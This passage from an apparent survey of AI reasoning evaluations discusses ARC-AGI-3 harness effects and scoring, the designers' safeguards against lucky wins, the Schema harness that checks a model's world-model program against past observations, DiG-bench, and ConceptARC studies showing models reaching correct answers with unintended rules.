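The audit also treats the model's written reasoning as a record of what it believed, a kind of evidence that Kim and Kim distrust. In ka59, though, Opus's actions matched its stated theory that clicking fills targets, since it clicked again and again. This is stronger evidence of a wrong theory than Skinner had, because he could only observe his pigeons' behaviour.

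### The reasoning that the harness discarded

In July 2026 OpenAI offered a different explanation for low scores on ARC-AGI-3. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, yet scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. Prompted by ARC Prize's audit of GPT-5.5, OpenAI looked at some of the newer model's attempts and found two problems with the official harness.

After each action, the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again before every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

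OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises older material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol won all six levels with the new settings. It could learn the game once it could keep its earlier reasoning, even though a model that gets stuck after winning Level 1 looks as though it hasn't learned the game.

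If the same 175,000-character limit applied to Opus in May, and each action produced one screen, the dropped messages do not explain where the teleport theory came from. A screen of 64 by 64 cells takes up 4,096 characters at one character per cell, so about 42 screens fit within the limit. That is enough for Opus to see all or nearly all of Level 1 of ka59 while playing it.

They could explain more about ar25. By step 227, the screens from step 4, when Opus recognised the mirrored movement, would have been long gone. About 40 actions later, the screens that revealed the movable axis would have gone too. Unless Opus had kept good notes, it may have forgotten what it had found.

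Claude's loss of its reasoning could also have helped the wrong theory in ka59 survive. A short note that a click teleports the character might have remained after the harness discarded any doubts Claude had about it. This is only a possibility. A better memory would also preserve wrong theories as well as right ones, so a model still has to test its theory, as Schema does.

OpenAI's experiment may apply more to GPT-5.5 than to Opus. A model that has to interpret the game again before every move will probably keep switching between interpretations of what kind of game it is, and ARC Prize described GPT-5.5 as doing this. But OpenAI ran the experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol, so this too is a guess.

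It is also unclear whether Opus lost its reasoning in the same way. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If it had, discarded reasoning would explain less about Opus. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* also reports an update to the original prompt after GPT and Gemini models responded to it differently from other models.

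Claude models' scores can depend on the harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's own harness, against an official 30.16%. But Opus 5 is a later model, and comparing two whole harnesses does not show which feature made the difference. To find out what happened in ka59, someone would have to run Opus 4.7 again with its reasoning kept and see whether it still clicked on the targets.

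ARC Prize defended its standard setup as a fair way to compare models from different companies, though its co-founder François Chollet accepted OpenAI's settings. The Decoder reports that Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer, if companies clearly report the settings and the cost.

### Scores since May

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. As ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains, the Standard harness carries forward the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI had done. These are official scores on the semi-private games:

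| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that Opus 5 also completed five public games that no model had beaten before. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% with the Provider Adapter at every level of reasoning effort, even with reasoning turned off. With the Standard harness, its best score was 62.7%, at maximum effort.

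TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. This made the improvement look larger than it was on the Standard harness, where the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain for two months.

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. That list does not include the harness, but Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra used a provider adapter for its perfect score.

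The May audit therefore shows how two particular models failed in the settings of that time, and the best models now solve these games. Some other recent models still score very low. Inception's Mercury 3 Preview scored 0.17% in October, about the same as Opus 4.7 in May, although the score alone does not show whether it fails for the same reasons.

Lucky wins are also a poor explanation for the newest results. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed them. ARC Prize found that the model's notes recorded the objects, their positions and the rules in a precise shorthand of its own. A model with a wrong theory would have to be lucky on level after level to do as well, including on later levels where, as on Level 2 of ka59, a misreading that did no harm earlier hinders play.

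## How the ARC-AGI-3 designers limited what luck can earn

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper in which the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the benchmark of the same name, describes the first level of every game as a tutorial. This level has to be easy because players get no instructions, and the designers accept that a player will sometimes win it by playing at random, without understanding the game. They tried to make lucky wins rare on later levels and to keep luck from adding much to the score.

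The designers had seen how much a program could achieve by luck in a preview competition in the summer of 2025. The winning program, StochasticGoose, learned to predict which actions would change the screen, so it could search more efficiently than at random. It completed 18 levels and used 255,964 actions. In *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), ARC Prize concluded that some of the games were "too friendly to random search".

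In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) tested a program that chose every action at random. With up to 4,000 actions in each of the six preview games, it typically completed nine levels in total, six of them in the three games that competitors had not seen. A system built on the language model GPT-4.1 completed five levels in those three games with about as many actions.

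### Random play and the map of a level

Before accepting a game for the full benchmark, the designers had software play it at random. A game passed only if the software won no levels in a first run of up to 50,000 steps and no levels after the tutorial in a second run of 1,000,000 steps. A third run, also of 1,000,000 steps, checked for crashes and other faults.

A million random steps without a win is fairly strong evidence that random play rarely wins a level. If it won once every 333,000 steps on average, a million steps would pass without a win only about 5% of the time.

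The designers also estimated the chance of a random win by mapping the level. Their software starts at the opening state, takes each available action and records the state that follows. It repeats this from every new state, recording each state only once even if several routes lead to it, and marks the states in which the player has won.

The standard way to get a probability from such a map is to work backwards. A state in which the player has won has a win probability of 1, and a state in which the player has lost for good has 0. For any other state, the probability is the average over the states that its actions lead to. Suppose a state offers four actions, of which one wins, one loses and two change nothing. Its win probability *p* is then:

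*p* = ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ½ × *p*

This gives *p* = ½. A computer can solve the equations for all the states together.

Some levels have too many states to map completely, but a partial map still puts upper and lower bounds on the chance that random play wins. If random play has a 5 in 100,000 chance of reaching a win on the map and a 2 in 100,000 chance of reaching an unmapped state first, the true chance of a win is between 5 and 7 in 100,000. The level would pass, because even 7 in 100,000 is below the designers' threshold of 1 in 10,000.

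The designers illustrate the method with a map of the first level of ls20, a game in which the player carries a symbol and has to transform it until it matches its destination. The same states appear three times on the map because the player has three lives. Random play wins this level 1 time in 355, about 28 times as often as the threshold allows.

The designers do not explain the exception, but it fits their view that random play may win an opening level. Opening levels are also exempt in the second random run, so the designers probably meant the threshold to apply only to later levels. ls20 is also one of the preview games, which ARC Prize released before it learned how well random search could do.

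### What a win is worth

The designers call their score Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions that the AI system took to win it, then:

level score = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

A level that the system does not win scores 0.

To set the baseline for each level, ARC Prize has about ten people play the game for the first time and takes the median number of actions among those who completed the level. It originally used the second-best person's count. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives luck as one reason for the change. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the shortest route out of reach, however well the person played afterwards, so one tester's lucky guess could set a standard that equally good players would miss.

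Because the score squares the ratio of baseline actions to actions taken, long searches earn almost no credit. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% of the credit for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The preview competition used an earlier efficiency-based score, which also penalized long searches. Rudakov's entry, which explored each level systematically, completed 12 levels in 278,158 actions and scored 3.64%. The GPT-4.1 system completed only 5 levels, in 11,890 actions, but scored 8.04%.

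The cap of 1.15 limits what a system can gain from a fluke or a bug. Suppose people need 20 actions to finish a level and a system happens to find a trick that wins in 2. Without the cap, squaring the ratio of 20 to 2 would give the system 100 times the normal credit. With the cap, it gets 1.32 times the normal credit under the paper's formula, although ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the maximum as 1.15.

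Within a game, each level has a weight equal to its number. If *S*₁ is the score for Level 1, and so on up to Level *n*, then:

game score = (1 × *S*₁ + 2 × *S*₂ + … + *n* × *S*ₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

The score for each game is also capped. A system that wins only the first *k* of *n* levels can score at most (1 + … + *k*) / (1 + … + *n*), however quickly it wins them. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

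The designers illustrate the weights with a game of five levels, in which Level 1 counts for 1/15 of the score. The table adds a game of seven levels, the length of ka59:

| Levels won | Actions compared with the baseline | Five-level game | Seven-level game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | The same | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Level 1 only | Twice as many | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Level 1 only | Half as many | 6.7% | 3.6% |
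| Levels 1 to 4 | The same | 66.7% | 35.7% |
| All levels | The same | 100% | 100% |
| All levels | Twice as many | 25% | 25% |

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 2.04% on ka59 for winning Level 1 with its teleport theory. This was 57% of the available 3.57%, which implies a human baseline of about 28 actions, compared with the model's 37. The run on ar25, which has eight levels, scored 0.15% for a win the model had better reason to expect. By the same arithmetic, that run took about 4.3 times as many actions as the baseline, so most of the gap between the two scores comes from speed.

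The designers require at least six levels in a game, so Level 1 can never count for more than 1/21 of the game's score. A system that won only the first level of every game could not score above 4.8%. Level 1 wins could therefore account for the full scores of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in May, but not for later models' scores of 30% or more.

### Why later levels test the first theory

The extra weight on later levels would do little good if those levels only repeated the first one on a larger scale. The designers considered such repetition bad design and wanted each game to have several mechanics, with later levels that require players to combine what they learned earlier.

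Rudakov and colleagues describe how this works in ls20. On Level 1, the player has to use an object to change the shape of a key so that it opens the exit. Level 2 adds refills for the player's limited supply of steps, and Level 3 requires the key to be the right colour as well. Suppose a player wins Level 1 believing that the object is a switch that unlocks the exit. The player could still believe this after Level 2, since refills don't contradict it, and would then have no reason on Level 3 to look for a way to change the key's colour.

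A wrong theory that happened to work on Level 1 would work again on another copy of that level. A level that uses the old mechanic for a new purpose is more likely to expose the error, and several test inputs in a grid puzzle can also help expose it.

People's results on ka59 suggest that winning the first level doesn't reliably show whether a player can win later ones. Ten people played the game, and seven won Level 1. Two of those seven got no further, while the other five each won at least five levels, and three of them finished the game. Seven players are too few for a reliable rate, and the two who stopped may have run out of time or patience, but Level 2 seems to have separated the players much better than Level 1 did.

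Search can also fail on later levels, though it doesn't always. Rudakov and colleagues' program had no theory of any game. It kept a map of the states it had visited and headed for the nearest untried action. On ls20 it took a median of 124 steps to win Level 1 and about 3,200 to win Level 2, and it never won Level 3. On another preview game, as66, it won all nine levels in every run.

### Wrong theories play better than chance

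The random-play tests deal with players that press buttons at random, and even the easy first level of ls20 is a good test against them. In the earlier example, 20% of systems understand the task and pass 90% of the time. If all the others won 1 time in 355, about 99% of the winners would understand the task.

A system with a wrong theory usually does much better than that. Suppose a player wins a level by clicking the same object three times in a row, and the object covers 25 of the 4,096 cells. Three random clicks would all land on it about once in 4.4 million tries, so the level would easily meet the threshold. But a player who notices the object may click it three times for the wrong reason and win at the first attempt. Neither the random runs nor the map would show how easily a player with a wrong theory can win this level.

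Efficiency scoring doesn't solve this problem, because a model with a wrong theory that fits the level still wins quickly. ARC Prize observed in September that leading models generally play at about human speed once they "understand" a game's mechanics. Opus took 37 actions on ka59, against a baseline of about 28, which looks much like the pace of a model that understands the game.

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a run in which an agent using GPT-5.4 won the first level of the game tn36 in 11 actions, then spent 1,549 on the second without winning it. The agent scored 3.57%, which is full credit for Level 1 of a seven-level game. Its score would be the same whether it won Level 1 with a wrong theory or understood that level perfectly and then met something harder.

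The formula can even rank a lucky win above a much better performance. In a six-level game, a system that wins Level 1 in as many actions as a human and then fails scores 4.8%. A system that wins all six levels but takes five times as many actions as a human, the most that ARC Prize's official tests allow, scores 4%.

Efficiency scoring also penalizes checking a theory. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, notes that every action used for an experiment counts toward the score. Suppose Opus had taken the baseline 28 actions on ka59 and 7 more to find out what a click does. Its credit for the level would have fallen from 100% to 64%, a loss of 1.3 points from the game score. Level 2 was worth up to 7.1 points, so the loss would have been small if the check had led to a win there. But the model never receives its score, and its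 plan was already working.

Rodionov suspects that his agent sometimes failed because it committed too early to a wrong model of the game. He suggests asking it to choose actions that could disprove its model. He also suggests having several agents build rival models while only one acts in the game, which would produce alternatives without using extra actions.

ARC Prize has published only 25 of the 135 games, so that developers cannot train a system on the rest or build their solutions into its harness. To show why this matters, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves. It also reports that one prize-winning competitor found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the competition leaderboard, which uses hidden games. But keeping games private does not rule out lucky wins, because a system can form a wrong theory of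 a game it has never seen, and a private game may have a first level as forgiving as that of ka59. Secrecy also makes lucky wins harder for outsiders to find, because they can study replays only of public games, such as the one in which ARC Prize found the teleport theory.

The designers could test for forgiving levels directly by writing simple programs that each follow a wrong theory and seeing which levels they win. The designers could take plausible mistakes, such as Opus's teleport theory, from replays of people and models. This would adapt Mancoridis and colleagues' keystone set to games. The designers could keep some forgiving levels at the start of a game, as long as a later level defeats the same theory, as Level 2 of ka59 did.

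## Schema, an agent system that tests its theory against every observation

Claude Opus 4.7 won Level 1 of ka59 with its teleport theory without ever having to predict what the screen would show after a click. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a harness that requires such predictions by having the model write its theory of a game as a computer program. The harness can then run the program on every action taken so far and compare the program's predictions with what the game showed.

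*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out that an agent cannot execute a rule written in prose, so it cannot check the rule against the recorded history.

### How the check works

The program *P* takes the current screen *o*ₜ, the chosen action *a*ₜ and a memory *z*ₜ of anything the screen doesn't show. It returns a prediction of the next screen, *ô*ₜ₊₁, and an updated memory:

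(*ô*ₜ₊₁, *z*ₜ₊₁) = *P*(*z*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

After *t* actions, the program is consistent with the history if its set of mismatches *M* is empty:

*M* = { *i* < *t* : *ô*ᵢ₊₁ ≄ *o*ᵢ₊₁ } = ∅

The program's predicted screen must match the screen that followed at every earlier step. The program must also predict wins and losses. When an ARC-AGI-3 level ends, the harness compares only the win or loss and ignores the final screen.

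In ls20, for example, a program predicted that the key would stay orange, but the key turned blue. The harness reported 138 correct predictions out of 139 and identified the step where the prediction failed. The model revised the program until it predicted all 139 correctly. The model then searched inside the program for a route, which uses no actions in the real game, and found one that takes 15 steps.

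When the model commits to a plan, the harness carries it out one action at a time. If the screen matches the prediction, the harness goes on to the next action without consulting the model. At the first mismatch it cancels the rest of the plan and shows the model what went wrong.

The model decides when to run the history check, and it may act on a program that has failed. In ar25, the final program got one of 268 steps wrong, but Schema still won every level with a full score. Another system, Twin, is stricter. According to *Memento 3* (2026), it can act on the program only after replaying the history.

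### An invented example

An invented game has five cells in a row, with an active piece (A), an idle piece (i) and a target (T). The player wins by moving the active piece onto the target. Clicking the idle piece makes it active and makes the other piece idle. But the player believes that a click teleports the active piece to the clicked cell, replacing whatever was there. This mistake resembles the one in ka59.

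| Action | What the game shows | What the teleport program predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A · · i T | – |
| Click the fourth cell | i · · A T | · · · A T |
| Move right | Win | Win |

The player wins in two actions, as the theory predicted, and outcome evaluation would record only that. But after the click, the program predicts an empty first cell where the game shows an idle piece, so it fails the history check. In Schema, the harness would have cancelled the move to the right before the player could win, and the model would have had to explain the leftover piece before continuing.

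The model could repair its program by adding a rule that a click makes the two pieces swap places. The rule would still be wrong, but it would predict every screen correctly as long as the pieces looked alike. A level with one large piece and one small one would expose the mistake.

A similar mistake happened in a real game of ls20. *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a model that stepped on a white plus, which turns the key, and concluded that it had collected the plus. The key now matched the goal. Both this account and the correct one predicted that the goal would open, so reaching the goal could not show which was right. Several replies later, the model noticed that the plus had never disappeared. A program that deleted the plus would presumably have failed as soon as the player stepped off it.

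### Scores with and without Schema

Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with the companies' own coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. Those harnesses already let a model keep notes and run code. The RHAE scores were:

| Model | Coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
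| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

Fable 5 won 14 games in its coding harness and all 25 in Schema, where it used 57% as many actions as the human baseline. The 99.2% score comes from Fable 5 alone. In July, Zeng and colleagues had announced a score of about 99% with two Claude models, which they got by rerunning the lower-scoring games with the second model and keeping the better result.

On ka59, Opus 4.8 won all seven levels in 431 actions, against a human baseline of 730. Its predecessor got stuck on Level 2, but the model and the harness both changed, so Schema may account for only part of the improvement.

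A theory can also remain useful for a long time. MazeBench is a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms, some with ice that the player slides across. GPT-6 Astra, playing through Schema, learned in one room how sliding works. Almost 25,000 actions later, it used the same rule to plan a 38-action route through a new ice maze, and every screen matched its prediction.

### Removing one part at a time

Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema one by one to find out which ones matter. They ran these tests with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games with the longest human baselines, 75 levels in all, and allowed 2,000 actions per game.

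| Version | RHAE |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
| Without the history check | 62.3% |
| Without planning inside the program | 59.2% |
| Theory written in prose | 58.8% |
| Without checks during execution | 52.4% |

Each part seems to help, but the smaller differences may be partly noise. The full system scored 72.9% in this test, whereas with the same model it averaged 84.8% on these ten games in the main test, based on the published score for each game. The limit of 2,000 actions does not explain the gap, because in the main test the system won all of its levels within 1,000 actions per game. If the gap of 12 points is ordinary variation between runs, that variation is as large as the apparent benefit of the history check. The drop of 20 points without checks during execution is harder to attribute to chance.

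The recorded game ar25 shows how checking against the history can help. A target covered the marker that shows which piece the player has selected, and a model without the history check rewrote the part of its program that works out the selection. The new version made better predictions on the current level but broke rules that had worked before. Agreement with the history fell from 97.7% (42 of 43 steps) to 65.2% (30 of 46). On the same sixteen steps from Level 1, the old version was right every time and the new one was right once. In this game, Opus 4.7 discovered a correct theory and then lost it. Rerunning the old steps would reveal such a loss immediately.

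In ls20, a model without checks during execution committed to a plan of 43 actions based on the assumption that it could use a refuelling station more than once. After the first action, the program predicted that the station would still be there, but the screen showed bare floor. The harness carried out the other 42 actions anyway, including a return to the used-up station, and the player ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after a prediction had failed within the same plan.

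These traces illustrate a mechanism, but a single comparison can mislead. Aioanei and colleagues took four games that a model had failed, restored each to a point before the failure, and let the same model continue ten times. It completed the level in 19 of the 40 attempts without any help. A researcher who tried a useless remedy once from such a point would therefore see it "work" about half the time by luck, and that success would seem to support the researcher's own theory.

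### Whether more checking is always better

Rodionov compared agents that kept their theory in prose with agents that wrote programs, including a version that checked its program by replaying the history, as Schema does. The version with the replay check scored highest in all six comparisons. Its lead over the same kind of agent without the check ranged from 0.6 to 8.6 points in the four settings where he tested both. That version also had ready-made templates and tools, so the check may not account for the whole lead.

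The check did not guarantee a good score either. In one game, r11l, the agent with the check scored 4.8% with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, while the agent with a prose theory scored 90.6%. With the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the prose agent completed every public level and scored 96.0%, compared with 98.8% for the agent with the check. A more capable model may do much of this checking unprompted, or need less of it.

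Weaker models rarely test their theories against every observation unless prompted. Aioanei and colleagues examined 100 games played by a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next small enough to run on one graphics card. The model wrote 145 programs that predicted the next state of a game, but only six compared their predictions with the record.

The researchers then trained the model to check more often. The share of replies that tested a newly written rule against the record rose from 18% to 82%, but the number of levels the model completed in 30 new games fell from 141 to 55. Its typical reply became more than three times as long, and it was given no extra time to play. Every training example contained a check, so the model had no chance to learn when checking was unnecessary. The training also changed other habits, so the checks themselves may not have caused the decline.

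Schema avoids some of this work because ordinary software compares the screens. The model still has to write and repair the program, but it doesn't have to reason through each comparison.

### DiG-bench asks what the rule implies

An evaluator can also look for wrong theories by asking what the rule implies for cases the player hasn't seen. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) presents 70 text games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Each screen is a short string of characters, and players have a limited number of lives and steps per level.

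Many of the games have a creative mode, where players can experiment without using up those steps. In one game, a player learns on Level 2 how to build a bridge, but on Level 3 the bridge is too short for the barrier. In creative mode, the player discovers that standing on a certain symbol makes the bridge three times as long. Unlike ARC-AGI-3, DiG-bench does not lower the score for extra actions, so a player loses nothing by testing a theory that already seems to work.

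For each of the 70 games, at least one person won on a first attempt, though this doesn't show how the average person would do. The best model in the original tests, Claude Opus 5, won 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18, but it won 69 when Battleday and colleagues told it the rules, so its main difficulty was discovering them.

The public game P-3 resembles Wason's 2-4-6 task with an exam at the end. The player submits strings made from the letters a, b, c and d and learns whether each one fits a hidden rule. Then comes a quiz of eight new strings, and each wrong answer costs a life. Zeng and colleagues report how GPT-6 Astra used Schema on Level 3:

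| Theory in the program | Strings it tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | a | Fits |
| Ends in a | b, c, d, ab, ba | None fits, so ba refutes the theory |
| Starts and ends in a | aa, aba, ac | All fit, so ac refutes the theory |
| More a's than b's | baa, abba, cad | baa and cad fit and abba does not, as predicted |

It then answered all eight quiz questions correctly. With either of its first two theories, it would have got only five right. A grader who checked just one answer could easily have missed the mistake, but grading the whole quiz would have exposed it.

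Even a perfect quiz score leaves some doubt about Astra's theory, because the rule "more a's than b's, and at most one b" gives the same answers for all twelve practice strings and all eight quiz strings. The player would have to try a string like aaabb to tell the two apart.

Zeng and colleagues ran Astra three times on the 21 public games. At medium effort, it won an average of 19.3 games with Schema and 8.7 with a basic harness. At maximum effort, the gap was much smaller, with averages of 20.3 and 18.0.

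DiG-bench still counts wins, so a player with a wrong theory can earn credit if the theory fits every level. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) keeps a record of the rules an agent discovered, separate from its score.

### What a perfect record leaves open

A program can reproduce the whole history and still be wrong about actions that nobody has tried. In cd82, the paint-pouring game, Aioanei and colleagues found a model that took winning a level as proof of its table of what each pour does, although the winning plan had not used the left pour. If the model had never tried a left pour, a history check would pass the table whatever its entry for that pour. In the extreme case, a program could pass by listing every past screen and the one that followed, without containing any general rule.

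*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measured how much an untested rule can matter. Language models wrote programs for board games, and a program was accepted if it correctly predicted every move in a sample of randomly played games. One accepted program lacked a tie-breaking rule that decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. The program was right about at least 98% of the positions that came up during planning, but a player using it won only 40% of its games against an opponent with the correct rules. An evenly matched player would have won about 50%.

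His formula for the expected harm is:

danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)ᴺ

Here the play cost is how much the missing rule lowers the win rate, rarity is the chance that a random game involves the rule, and *N* is the number of games in the sample. With a rarity of 2.5%, the rule never comes up in 36% of 40-game samples and about 8% of 100-game samples.

The choice of games can matter more than their number. Aguilar Martín built a faulty program for a game called Beacon. It passed 8,156 checks on a sample of 2,000 random games without a mismatch, then lost every game. When he replaced one of the random games with one played by a competent player, the test found four mismatches and rejected the program.

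The formula assumes independent random games, so it does not apply directly to Schema's history, which comes from the agent's own play. When an agent wins by luck, its history is a particularly poor test of its theory, because it mostly records the route on which the wrong theory worked. Schema lets the model plan a route to a situation that would test an uncertain rule, but does not require it to. When every prediction has been correct, the model has little reason to look for one that might fail.

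The evidence from ARC-AGI-3 also all comes from public games. Zeng and colleagues tested models whose training data ends before the benchmark's full release in March 2026, so they are unlikely to have memorised most of the solutions. Schema's developers could still have adjusted the system to suit these games, and Rodionov notes that ARC Prize intended the public set as an easier demonstration.

The method also depends on predicting the next observation and recognising a mismatch. This is relatively easy in ARC-AGI-3 because, according to ARC Prize, the mechanics are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same effect. One wrong prediction is therefore enough to refute a program. If chance made even a correct program mispredict 1% of steps, it would have only an 8% chance of getting through 252 steps without a mismatch. An evaluator would then have to decide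 how many mismatches to tolerate, and a wrong theory that rarely fails could also pass.

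## Correct grids from unintended rules in ConceptARC

A player who doubts a theory in an ARC-AGI-3 game can test it by trying another action. The older puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, don't allow such experiments. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change that follows a hidden rule. The solver must work out the rule from these examples and apply it to a test grid. An answer passes only if every cell is right, and the solver's theory has no effect on the score.

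In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) point out that a solver can get a counting puzzle right without counting. They therefore wrote ten easy puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with three test grids per puzzle. They hoped that no shortcut would work on most of the puzzles for a concept.

Models can still use shortcuts on single puzzles. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* looked for these shortcuts by asking models to state their rule along with their grid. Performance means what a solver does on the test, and competence means the ability the test's designers want to measure. The researchers gave all 480 test grids to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and compared the models' rules with those people had written for the 2023 benchmark. Much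 stronger models have since replaced these 2025 models, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

### Three kinds of rule

The researchers sorted the rules by hand. An intended rule fits the examples and uses the concept that the designers had in mind. An unintended rule also fits the examples, but in some other way. An incorrect rule doesn't fit them. One puzzle, in which the solver should remove the top and bottom objects, drew all three kinds:

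| Model | Its rule, shortened | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions | Intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and remove the first two | Unintended |
| o3 | Remove all the smallest objects | Incorrect |

Gemini could sort by colour number because the text version of a puzzle represents each colour as a digit from 0 to 9. The digits are arbitrary labels, but Gemini's rule happened to fit every example. Gemini then gave the wrong test grid, so ordinary grading would have detected the error.

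Ordinary grading missed a similar rule in a puzzle about the middle position. The input is a single row of cells, and the answer is one cell in the colour of the middle cell. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often and return the second smallest, or the only value if there is just one. The rule fit the examples and gave the right test grid. Gemini also got the right grid with a very similar rule.

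Some invented rows show how two such different rules can agree:

| Row | Middle value | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 2 6 2 2 | 6 | 6, the only value that appears once |
| 1 4 7 | 4 | 4, the second smallest of three values that appear once |
| 4 1 7 | 1 | 4, for the same reason |

The row 4 1 7 is 1 4 7 with the digits for two colours swapped. A person looking at the picture would see the same puzzle in different colours, but Claude's rule fails on it. Kim and Kim recommend this kind of surface change for testing whether a system has found the underlying relation.

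### How often another rule gave the right grid

The main comparison used text input, a medium level of reasoning effort and access to Python. People saw images. The four columns on the right divide up each solver's right grids:

| Solver | Right grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
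| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

The published percentages imply that o3's intended rules gave the right grid about 96% of the time, and its unintended rules about 55%. So one right grid multiplies the odds that o3's rule was intended rather than unintended by only about 1.7.

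Many of the unintended rules relied on the digits, as Claude's did. Others described individual cells rather than the objects the designers had in mind. For example, in a puzzle about cleaning up stray cells, o3 recoloured each cell to match most of its neighbours, without identifying the larger shapes it should have preserved.

### With images, the right rule and the wrong grid

When the researchers showed the models pictures of the grids, accuracy collapsed. But the models now stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid:

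| Model | Right grid, text | Intended rule, text | Right grid, images | Intended rule, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

The models often misread the pictures. They got the size of a grid wrong, put an object slightly out of place or confused the colours. The researchers found visual errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. A solver that understands the rule but misjudges the width of the grid scores zero, the same as a solver that doesn't understand the rule at all.

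Accuracy therefore overstated how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule when given text, and understated how often all three models found it when given images. It also distorted the ranking, since o3's accuracy on text was 20 percentage points higher than Claude's even though the two stated the intended rule equally often.

In the text tests, Claude got 55.0% of grids right and used the intended rule on 57.5%, but these were not all the same grids. It got about 49 right with some other rule and about 64 wrong with the intended one. The two scores are close because these cases nearly cancel out in the averages, so their closeness doesn't show that accuracy measures Claude's understanding well.

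### Do the labels and the stated rules hold up?

Classifying rules takes judgement, so four annotators independently classified the same 192 rules to measure how often they agreed. Any two of them agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap between o3 and people, but a consistent bias could explain part of it. Models tend to write about cells and columns where people write about shapes, and annotators may have judged the models' wording more strictly.

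A stated rule may also differ from the method the model used. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes growing doubt among researchers that a model's reasoning text faithfully represents how it works. The same doubt applies to the ConceptARC rules, although they are part of the final answer rather than the reasoning text.

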